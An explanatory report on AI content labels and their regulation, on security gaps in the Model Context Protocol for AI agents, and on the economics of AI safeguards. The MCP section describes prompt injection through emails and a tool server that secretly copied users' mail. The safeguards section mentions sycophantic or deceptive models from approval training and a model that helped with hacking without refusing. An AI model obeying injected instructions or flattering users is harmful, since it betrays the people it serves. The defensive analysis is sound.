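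Cameras are harder to change because people keep them for years. Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, and *Dream machine* (2026), a commentary on the creative industries, says most major camera makers supported the standard by late 2025. But support in new cameras doesn't help with photos from older ones. Adobe builds the standard into its editing programs, though a picture may also pass through software that doesn't support it.

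Platforms often remove marks even after reading them. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their files, downloaded those they could, and found most of the original marks gone. Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise their own companies' files, presumably because the tools check for watermarks. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded files. If someone downloads a labelled picture from another platform and reposts it, the next platform may therefore have much less evidence that AI made it.

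Viewers can also miss a label that a platform has applied. In a larger sample of posts, the same researchers found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. A label's wording also affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which people correctly understood "AI generated" but took "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

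### How much platforms label

The two most recent upload tests give these results:

| Platform | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The March figures come from Indicator, which posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The September figures come from Rijsbosch and colleagues, who used 17 files to make 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them. The two tests used different tools, and Indicator found that even the device used for uploading affected the result. The later test was also small, with at most 17 files per platform, so a single file changes a platform's score by at least 6 percentage points. Instagram's improvement is large enough that it is probably real, but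 its exact size is uncertain.

TikTok missed both OpenAI files that carried Content Credentials, even though it says it reads them. X missed files from Meta's and Adobe's tools. However, YouTube labelled a Luma video that had no machine-readable mark, possibly because of a detection system it introduced in May 2026.

Labels are less common on the posts where they matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among 400 posts found with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning fakes that could pass as genuine. Only 14, or 33%, carried an AI label from the platform. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

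With only 43 cases, the true labelling rate for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers also counted only clear fakes, so they may have missed the most convincing ones. Still, a lower rate than in the upload test makes sense, because the researchers left the marks on their own files, while someone posting fake war footage has a reason to remove them or use a tool that doesn't add any.

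### Who gains from a label

A news agency can benefit from signing its own photographs even if nobody else does, as long as its customers check the signatures. But an AI company that marks its output mostly helps strangers, and the main benefit to the company may be political. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a "grand bargain" in which regulators let companies build general-purpose AI tools and the companies invest in transparency in return.

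Labels can put people who post AI-made work at a disadvantage. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites several randomised experiments in which people rated AI-labelled content as less accurate, though other experiments found no significant effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts got less engagement. A creator who discloses AI use may therefore lose viewers to one who doesn't. Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market, where honest sellers do worse because buyers can't identify the dishonest ones.

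Platforms have mixed incentives too. Labels can help them limit the spread of low-quality AI content that annoys users, but if labels reduce clicks, platforms lose advertising income. Platforms also risk labelling human work as AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered a way to appeal this mistake.

Someone who wants to deceive people has the strongest reason to avoid a label. The simplest way is to choose a generator that doesn't mark its output, and open-weight models make this easier. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the models. Users control the surrounding software and can leave out a step that marks the content after it is generated. A developer can try to build the watermark into the model, but users can modify the model. These fakes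 would still be unmarked even if every major AI company and platform handled marks perfectly.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who offer AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must mark AI-made images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read, and make available a way to detect the marks. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

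These duties began on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add marks. Companies that breach the duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) show how much the AI Act leaves out. Private individuals don't have to disclose deepfakes they make for personal purposes, even if they post them on social media. Developers of open-source AI systems have to comply, but those who publish only a model, without a system built around it, don't. A platform that only carries other people's content has no duty under the Act to keep the marks on it, although the Commission says platforms are "strongly encouraged"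 to do so. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks but lists prominent labels for deepfakes as only one possible measure.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for combining several kinds of mark, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). As of November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Runway and xAI, which makes Grok, weren't on the list. But files from all three carried Content Credentials in the September test, so a company that hasn't signed may still be marking its output.

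California's AI Transparency Act took effect at almost the same time as the EU's rules, according to Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026). The act requires AI companies to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer users a visible one. It originally covered only systems with more than one million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that an amendment removed this threshold on September 30.

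California also goes further than the EU on platforms and cameras. As passed, a 2025 amendment required that, from January 1, 2027, large platforms look for standard origin data, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it. It gave camera and phone makers until 2028 to offer signed records on new devices. These duties cover the stages where many marks now disappear, but they can't help with files that never had a mark.

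China's rules took effect on September 1, 2025, and cover more of the chain from generation to distribution than the EU's. AI services must add a hidden label to the file's metadata, and a visible label if the content could confuse or mislead the public. Platforms must check the metadata and tell users whether content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. The rules also ban maliciously removing or forging labels. *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide by the marketing company Billo, dates the regulator's first public action over missing labels to April 2026.

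### Before or after the law?

Companies began labelling AI-made content well before any of these duties applied. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, dates Meta's labelling approach to February 2024. Goldman (2024), in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe's Content Credentials*, reported that TikTok was adopting automatic labels in May 2024. But EU lawmakers had reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so companies could already expect the duties.

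The early promises led to patchy results. Indicator published 516 posts for its first test in 2025 and found that all five platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-made content. By March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. X had no specific AI-labelling measures in January 2026, according to a British parliamentary briefing cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues. By August, it was labelling posts automatically.

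Much of the progress therefore came in the months before the EU and California deadlines. The approaching duties may have pushed companies to fix systems they had neglected, but other causes are possible. The standard was maturing, Indicator's tests embarrassed the platforms, and the growing volume of AI content gave them their own reasons to identify it. The EU's marking duty also doesn't cover platforms when they only carry content, so it can't directly explain why their labelling improved. However, several platforms also offer their own AI tools, which must comply.

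Chinese companies' products are slight evidence that a mandate leads companies to label AI-made content. In the September test, files from Kling and CapCut carried both metadata and a visible watermark, the two kinds of label that China requires. Google's Gemini also added both, so the Chinese companies may have had reasons other than the mandate.

### Do partial labels make other fakes more believable?

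If people get used to seeing labels on AI-made pictures, they may assume that a picture without one is real. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) calls this the implied truth effect and cites research in which it persisted even after participants had read an explanation of the labelling policy. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies that raise similar concerns, including some in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI images that had no label and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

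This trust can be especially misplaced when labels catch mainly honest users. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, of which 160 are harmless AI images and 40 (4%) are deceptive fakes. If the platform labels 150 of the harmless images and none of the fakes, the fakes make up 4.7% of the 850 unlabelled pictures. Viewers are now more inclined to trust an unlabelled picture, even though it is slightly more likely to be a deceptive fake. If the platform also labelled half of the fakes, the share would fall to 2.4%, and a little extra trust would be reasonable.

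Fakes can do harm even when they are labelled. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written arguments about public policy on 1,601 Americans. Telling people that AI had written an argument didn't significantly change how persuasive it was. This may not apply to fake photographs, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, while a news photo is persuasive because people think it shows a real event. But Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite a study in which deepfake videos still influenced viewers despite a warning.

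The main reply to these concerns is that origin marks are more useful for proving that honest material is genuine than for detecting fakes. *Dream machine* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, thinks detecting and labeling everything synthetic is hopeless and would rather concentrate on "fingerprinting real media". A newspaper could sign its photographs so readers could confirm their source. The newspaper would have its own reason to do this, and forgers who avoid marks couldn't fake its signature. The argument could still be right even though Mosseri has an interest in it, since it would move much of the work from platforms to cameras and publishers.

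Signing real pictures creates a similar problem for people whose pictures are unsigned. If readers come to expect a signature, they may dismiss genuine footage from a witness with an old phone, or from someone who removed the signature to stay anonymous. Indicator already lists real images that people wrongly dismiss as synthetic among the challenges of AI content. Publishers would also depend on platforms to preserve their signatures, and most platforms now fail to do so.

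The concern about unlabelled fakes is stronger for social media feeds, where people scroll quickly and learn almost nothing from a missing label. Mosseri's argument is more convincing when the recipient knows what to expect and is willing to check. A picture desk or an insurer can ask for signed originals from people it regularly deals with, and can investigate an unsigned picture instead of rejecting it. It can do this before most cameras sign their photos, and without relying on a social network to keep the record intact.

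## Security in the protocols that connect AI agents to tools

AI agents can send emails, edit files or move money on a user's behalf, and many reach these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024, it didn't require remote servers to check who was connecting. In 2026, about two in five of the live remote servers that researchers found still made no such check. Bucknall and colleagues warn that agent protocols may repeat the internet's early mistake of growing first and adding security later.

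### What MCP does

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes tools as functions the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. Without a shared protocol, developers may have to connect each agent to each tool separately, so ten AI apps and 50 services could need 500 connections. With a shared protocol, each app and each service needs to implement it only once, for a total of 60 implementations.

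Suppose Alice asks an agent to find a free afternoon and email a colleague about it:

1. Her AI app connects to two MCP servers, small programs that offer tools for her calendar and her email.
2. Each server sends the app a list of its tools with descriptions.
3. The model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool, and the app passes the request to the server.
4. The server carries out the request on Alice's account and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

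A local server runs on Alice's own computer, while a remote one runs on somebody else's. Either kind can expose her data. If a remote server doesn't check who is connecting, a stranger can use its tools. A server's developer may also be dishonest. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address.

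Even if both servers are honest and well run, somebody can send Alice an email containing instructions for the model, which may follow them as if they came from her. This is called prompt injection. Stein points out that an agent can act on such instructions only if it has the tools to do so. An agent that can read Alice's email but can't send anything is therefore less dangerous.

Agents increasingly have tools for acting. Stein estimated use from downloads and found that the share going to tools that change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues cite Stein's count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers by that month, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers. The comparison is less striking after Stein's filtering, which removed duplicates, servers that no one had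 starred, and entries that weren't clearly working servers, and left only 19,388. However, the count also leaves out private servers.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's blog (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the ready-made code for building MCP apps and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of over 400 million, a fourfold increase during the year. These figures don't show how many people use the kits, because one developer's systems may download the same kit many times.

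### Why security might fall behind

The internet began as a small network of academics who largely trusted one another. In November 1988, a student's self-replicating program disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those connected. When secure protocols arrived, they had to compete with insecure ones that people already used.

Bucknall and colleagues divide the resulting obstacles into two kinds. Practical obstacles include the cost of the work, interruptions to service, and the need to keep working with older systems. Economic obstacles arise when an operator gains little by moving first, or when people compare the cost of security with the insecure version they already have. They call the accumulated result a security deficit, which costs more to fix as more people depend on the protocol.

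MCP also began in a more trusted setting. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, MCP was originally meant to connect a single AI app to a server on the same computer. Developers then began putting servers online, where strangers could reach them.

### Adding logins afterwards

In March 2025 the MCP specification added OAuth, a system that lets a user give an app limited access to an account without telling it the password. The user logs in to the service and approves the request. The service then sends the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for access. Bucknall and colleagues call OAuth an optional feature, while *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the mandatory framework for logins over the web. Both can be right if servers could choose whether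 to require a login but had to use OAuth when they did.

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines:

| How the server checks who is connecting | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| No check | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 30.45% |
| A fixed key, which works like a password | 29.00% |

The first row probably overstates the danger. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave access to a customer database of over 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The search missed servers behind company firewalls. The researchers ran it only once, so it can't show whether logins are becoming more common.

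As with HTTPS, a count of servers may poorly reflect ordinary use. In Stein's data, servers published by established companies accounted for about 5% of the tools but 58% of the downloads. If those servers are better protected, most use is safer than the table suggests. Neither study measured the share of tool calls that a login protects.

### The registration method that stayed

Before a service can send an app a code, it needs the app's identity and an address to send the code to. Registering every AI app with every server by hand would be impractical, so the 2025 specification recommended dynamic client registration, which lets apps register automatically. If the service doesn't check registrations properly, an attacker can register too and may obtain an approval that Alice thought she was giving to a familiar app.

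Zhou and colleagues found a flaw of this general kind in 115 (96.6%) of the 119 servers they could test fully. All 119 used automatic registration, and they made up about a tenth of the 1,118 servers that advertised it. The researchers had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be safer. The result is alarming, but it doesn't apply to MCP servers in general.

MCP may also have inherited some of its problems from OAuth. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers failed to address at least one known threat. But a check that ties the one-time code to the app that requested it was missing or avoidable on 68% of the MCP servers, compared with 43% of the ordinary providers that supported it. The studies used different samples and methods, so this is only a rough sign that MCP servers are worse.

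In November 2025 the specification began to recommend a safer method, in which an app publishes its details at a web address and the service looks them up there. It kept the old method for services that couldn't use the new one. In July 2026 the project formally marked the old method for removal. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months' notice, so the old method will remain in the specification until at least July 2027.

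Until then, operators can restrict automatic registration themselves, although a strict list of permitted apps may shut out legitimate ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers built only enough of OAuth to get apps connected and left out the security checks. An app still works without a check, so developers and users may not notice that it's missing.

### Who should prevent unsafe launches?

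In April 2026, a dispute arose over local servers. When an AI app starts one, the official MCP software runs the command in the app's settings. An attacker who can influence those settings may be able to run a harmful program instead. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in MCP itself. The security company says it ran commands on six live platforms, and that 9 of 11 registries, the directories where people find servers, accepted a malicious test server.

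OX Security asked Anthropic to make the official software launch only verified servers or commands on an approved list. Anthropic declined, as Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports, and called the behaviour "expected". In its view, AI app developers must keep untrusted material out of the settings. The Model Context Protocol security policy similarly warns that launching a local server doesn't isolate it from the rest of the computer, and makes whoever deploys the server responsible for isolating it.

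Anthropic's argument has some merit, because any software that starts other programs has to trust the instructions it is given. Bucknall and colleagues add that launching only verified servers would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Each server's author would have had to publish a file in a new format, so OX Security's claim that a central change would instantly protect everyone is too optimistic. OX Security also sells protection against this problem, and its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is an estimate.

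OX Security found that developers of many different products had made similar mistakes. Anderson's work on liability suggests giving responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A small group maintains the official software, while thousands of developers with varying expertise build on it, so a safer default that developers could override would probably have been better than relying on every developer to avoid the mistakes. An approved list would disrupt fewer servers than a new file format, but it wouldn't be enough alone, because OX Security got around such a list in one product.

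### How far the comparison with the internet holds

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that the conditions for a security deficit exist in MCP, not that MCP has one. Counting flaws can't show whether it does, because their argument is about how flaws become harder to fix over time. Their best example so far is the old registration method. The safer method works only when both the app and the service support it, so whoever drops the old one first may lose connections.

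Requiring a login is different because a company benefits immediately from protecting its own customer database. There is therefore little reason to expect adoption of logins to stall on servers with valuable data, although careless operators will still leave some open.

MCP is also still flexible. Its July 2026 release removed the opening exchange between app and server and changed how they keep track of a conversation, so many developers had to rewrite code. These changes mainly made servers easier to run at scale, which developers had asked for. The same release tightened some login rules but left the old registration method working. The internet's predecessor network also changed abruptly on January 1, 1983, when it permanently replaced its original protocol with the one the internet uses now. That was possible on a small network under one authority, but it would be almost unthinkable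 on today's internet. MCP may lose its flexibility in the same way.

AI could make later upgrades easier. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. If coding agents can write servers, they can probably update them too, but someone still has to ask them to, and nobody does that for abandoned servers.

AI models have no close equivalent in the history of internet protocols. Bucknall and colleagues observe that people's susceptibility to scams stays fairly stable, while developers replace models every few months. One update could make millions of agents better at ignoring hostile instructions without any work by server operators, but it could also introduce new weaknesses.

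The comparison is weakest for prompt injection. Working versions of HTTPS and DNSSEC existed for years before most people adopted them, whereas there is still no dependable way to stop a model from following instructions hidden in an email. Requiring a login doesn't help, because the agent already has permission to use the user's account. Free tools and mandates can't spread a dependable defence until one exists, but they could encourage developers to limit what an agent can do.

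### Certificates, warnings and purchasing rules for agents

Bucknall and colleagues suggest three measures based on what helped HTTPS spread. A service could scan and certify MCP servers automatically and for free, much as Let's Encrypt certifies websites. Official software could warn users about unverified servers, as browsers do about insecure pages. Large companies and government agencies could require certification for critical servers.

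Certification is harder for MCP servers than for websites. A computer can check in seconds that someone controls a domain name, but no such quick test shows that a server is safe. A scan of the Postmark server's first 15 versions might have found nothing wrong, so certifiers would have to check every new version. Even that may not be enough for a remote server, because its operator can change it without sending users anything to inspect. If certificates were easy to get, dishonest developers might also be especially likely to seek them, as Edelman found with certified websites.

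Scanning could still catch known mistakes, such as a missing login or careless registration. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has postponed source-code scanning and some protections against deceptive tool descriptions to later versions. Certifiers would first need to establish a server's identity and origin, and the MCP project has working groups whose subjects include both.

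People would learn to ignore warnings about MCP servers that lack a new certificate, because almost every server would lack one at first. Chrome made its warnings strict only once insecure pages were rare. Many agents also work while their users are doing something else, so nobody may see a warning in time. Blocking risky connections by default would protect those users better, but only once enough servers could meet the requirements.

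MCP's specification requires users to "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Herley's argument about security advice applies here, because a person who reviews every step loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

A purchasing rule seems the most promising of the three for business software. A company that improves a product for a government buyer may sell the same version to everyone, whereas the federal HTTPS order covered only the government's own websites. The rule would do little for hobbyists' servers. It also needs a precise standard to refer to, and government work on agent security is at an early stage. NIST has published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents and has asked for comments on agent security. Bucknall and colleagues accept that their suggestions can help only once the protocol defines the protections, and say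 that it still lacks many critical ones.

### Could eight companies act as a gatekeeper?

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects. Its eight top-tier members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The second tier shares one board seat, and lower tiers have none. The charter allows no more than eight top-tier members, and for the first three years Anthropic, Block or OpenAI can veto changes to it.

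Two lead maintainers have final authority over MCP and hold their positions for life. They and the six core maintainers below them all work for the same eight companies. By contrast, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most internet protocols, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants fills many senior posts, and a similar committee can remove those leaders. But the IETF is less open than these procedures suggest, since the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32–42% of its draft standards in the 2010s.

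Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders, whom other contributors cannot remove, could favour their employers' products or refuse security measures that their employers dislike. They don't accuse the leaders of abusing their position, and they recognise that concentrated control could also help security, because a small group can make an unpopular improvement without persuading everyone.

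Controlling the specification isn't enough to make these companies gatekeepers, however. Zhou and colleagues' results show that developers often depart from MCP's recommendations without being cut off. The official development kits have more influence than the specification, because a safe default in a new version reaches every project that installs it. But it wouldn't reach servers that nobody updates, just as the post-quantum upgrade didn't reach many of the servers run by Cloudflare's customers.

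The companies that make popular AI apps have more leverage. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support MCP in their products, and they could refuse to connect to servers that lack a basic protection. An app that did this alone would offer fewer tools than its rivals, so the companies have good reason to agree on a date to start. They would need clear technical criteria, because they also sell tools and could use a security rule to exclude competitors. Regulators had a similar concern about Apple's tracking prompt.

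The old registration method would be a good place to start. If the major apps stopped using it on the same day, operators who wanted to keep those apps' users would have to upgrade. WhatsApp did something similar when it let its unencrypted versions expire, but it controlled every copy of its app. The companies behind the major apps would have to agree among themselves, and the specification doesn't yet give a removal date.

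## Safeguards in AI models: which ones customers pay for

A login requirement keeps strangers away from an AI agent's tools, but it doesn't stop the model from misusing them. Preventing that takes safeguards, which are measures in or around a model against harmful behaviour or misuse. For example, a provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Some safeguards also make a model more useful to paying customers, so companies have a commercial reason to develop them. Others mainly protect people who have never used the model, and can make it less useful to its users.

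### Who suffers without a safeguard

| Who suffers | Examples | Why a company might pay to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | False answers, leaked data | Customers may switch to a more reliable model |
| The deployer | A shop's chatbot insults people or gives them bad legal advice | The deployer loses business or pays a penalty |
| Outsiders | A model helps with a cyberattack, or escapes its developer's control | Mainly law, public pressure or the company's own principles |

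These groups overlap. An AI assistant that leaks a hospital's records harms the patients as well as the hospital that pays for the assistant. A company can also lose business if someone traces harm to outsiders back to its model.

Sometimes the customer wants the harmful output. A safeguard would make an image generator worse for someone who wants to create a fake nude picture of a classmate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use such images in the *International AI Safety Report* to illustrate market failure, because the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to victims. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread widely, appears late or is hard to trace.

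Bengio and colleagues add that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. They also say it is unclear how existing liability law applies when one company builds a model, another puts it into a product and a third uses the product.

### Training that made models more useful

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of a safeguard that spread because customers benefited. In 2022 a team at OpenAI led by Long Ouyang used it to make InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it, so a question might get more questions in reply. The team changed this in three steps:

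1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained the model to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings.
3. The first model produced new answers, and the team trained it towards those that the second model scored highly.

People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often when working from a given text. OpenAI soon made these models the default for its paying customers, which even a company that didn't care about safety would have had good reason to do.

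InstructGPT's training method was less effective against harmful requests. The model produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it better at following harmful ones, unless the people giving feedback rate those answers poorly.

Customers' approval can also be a poor guide to their own interests. Bengio and colleagues warn that too much training for approval can make models deceptive, or lead them to tell people what they want to hear. They cite a study in which training models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well as the others on standard tests, so a buyer who compared test scores wouldn't have noticed the lower quality, much like a buyer in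 Akerlof's used-car market.

### How much safety will companies buy?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which companies pay for safety only because accidents cost them money. One provider supplies a model to several competing deployers. The deployers might be travel agencies whose chatbots occasionally give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency's reputation suffers when this happens, but the provider's doesn't. The companies make their decisions in this order:

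1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and use for training.
2. It bargains with each deployer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, which determines prices and profits.

At each step, every company maximises its own profit and takes into account what will happen later. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

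c = a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of effective safety data, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs that more data can reduce, and β is how quickly data reduces them. A deployer's own data counts in full because it fits the deployer's business. The provider's data is more general, so Tsoy discounts it by raising its quantity to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is 0.5, 100 items from the provider are worth 10 of the deployer's own.

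Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.4 and β = 0.5. The cost is 0.30 with 16 items of effective data, 0.25 with 64 and 0.225 with 256. The first 48 extra items save 0.05 per sale, but the next 192 save only 0.025. At some point another item costs more than it saves, so even a deployer that pays for every accident will stop adding data before it has prevented them all. Tsoy notes that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb used the same formula in 2002 to describe how spending on computer security reduces the risk of a breach.

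### Why deployers may spend more than their industry would like

A deployer that cuts its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking business from its rivals. The sales it takes from rivals benefit the deployer but aren't a gain for the industry as a whole. Competing deployers may therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Under Tsoy's formulas, if four deployers sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), half of what each gains by cutting its costs comes at its rivals' expense. If competition in this example leads each deployer to use 64 items of effective data, total industry profit would be highest at about 40 each.

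Competition can push spending above the level that maximizes the industry's profits and still leave it below the level that is best for the public. Counting consumers' gains from cheaper products, the best level in this example is about 69 items, slightly more than competition delivers. With more deployers or more similar products, competition can exceed that level too. However, Tsoy's main measure of public benefit leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, and counting that harm would often justify more spending.

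Competition doesn't always increase spending on safety. Each extra deployer reduces the others' sales and profits, so they have less to gain from preventing accidents. The same can happen when products become more alike.

### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider's data makes every deployer's product safer, so collecting it once is often cheaper than having each deployer collect its own. But the provider earns money from the data only through its fees, which it negotiates after paying for the data. It gets only part of the value it creates, so it may collect too little.

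Suppose an item of data costs the provider 1 and a deployer 10, and the provider gets half of the joint gain in each negotiation. Suppose also that the provider charges a fixed subscription on top of its running costs, and that its data is discounted by a power of 0.5, so 100 of its items are worth 10 items to each deployer. With four deployers, the provider collects about 100 items. The industry's total profit would be highest at about 400 items, which would be worth 20 to each deployer.

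The deployers still bring their products up to 64 items, so in this case the provider's low spending doesn't make the products less safe. But each deployer has to buy 54 items instead of 44, so the four together spend 400 more, while the provider saves 300. The deployers would all be better off if they jointly paid the provider to collect more, but each negotiates with it separately. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. In a market where deployers add no data of their own, any shortfall in the provider's data would make the products less safe.

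A government could require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, this never lowers total investment in safety, though very strict rules could lead deployers to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one deployer, weak rules could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to simplifications in the earlier model, but his own result assumes perfect enforcement.

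Moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider has no effect on safety in Tsoy's model, because the companies bargain over every fee and the provider charges more to cover the liability. In Anderson's cash machine example, it mattered a great deal whether the bank or the customer was liable for fraud, because customers couldn't negotiate with their bank over who would pay.

The model is of little use for studying safeguards that protect outsiders. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors, which become steadily rarer with more training data. The formula also counts only the accident costs that the companies pay. If nine tenths of the avoidable costs fell on outsiders who couldn't recover them, the deployer's b would drop from 0.4 to 0.04. A deployer that would otherwise have used 64 items would then rationally use about 14, even though the accidents would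 do just as much harm.

### False answers and what buyers want

False answers harm the customer directly, so competition should be good at reducing them. But a model that guesses less isn't always the better buy, because the number of false answers also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest. The first gives five false answers and the second six. A buyer could reasonably prefer the first, especially for work that is easy to check, such as code that a programmer can run. Someone who asks a medical question may have no quick way to check the answer.

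How much guessing hurts a model's sales depends on its buyers. If most of them wouldn't accept guessing, a company would struggle to sell a model that often did it. But some buyers may not know how often a model guesses, and others may care more about its ability or price.

None of this directly shows what buyers pay for. A good test would offer customers two versions of a model that differ only in one safeguard, and measure how much more they would pay for the safer one. Companies' statements to customers are weaker evidence. Yew and Judge note in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that when Anthropic introduced its policy on catastrophic risks in 2023, it assured businesses that the policy wouldn't change current uses of its Claude models or disrupt their availability. Anthropic apparently expected customers to worry that the policy would interfere with their use of Claude, though some may also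 have valued it.

### Moonshot removes some hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. Nearly all the benefit goes to outsiders, since few honest customers need a model that can break into computers.

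Refusal training is a weak safeguard for an open-weight model, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. It may not have worked in Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, even before any retraining. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that the model helped with offensive hacking without refusing. Removing harmful material from the training data is more durable, because users then have to teach the model the missing skills. But finding all of it is hard, and some of it also has legitimate uses.

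Moonshot tested several models on exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Attackers can also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher, and one company's restraint protects the public less when a similar product is freely available. These are Moonshot's own results, and the test doesn't measure how many attacks the cuts will prevent.

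The cuts don't seem to have hurt ordinary customers much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. False claims do affect customers, and on Moonshot's own stress test, their share fell from 23.4% to 8.3% with the new model. But the cuts may have hurt security professionals who use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

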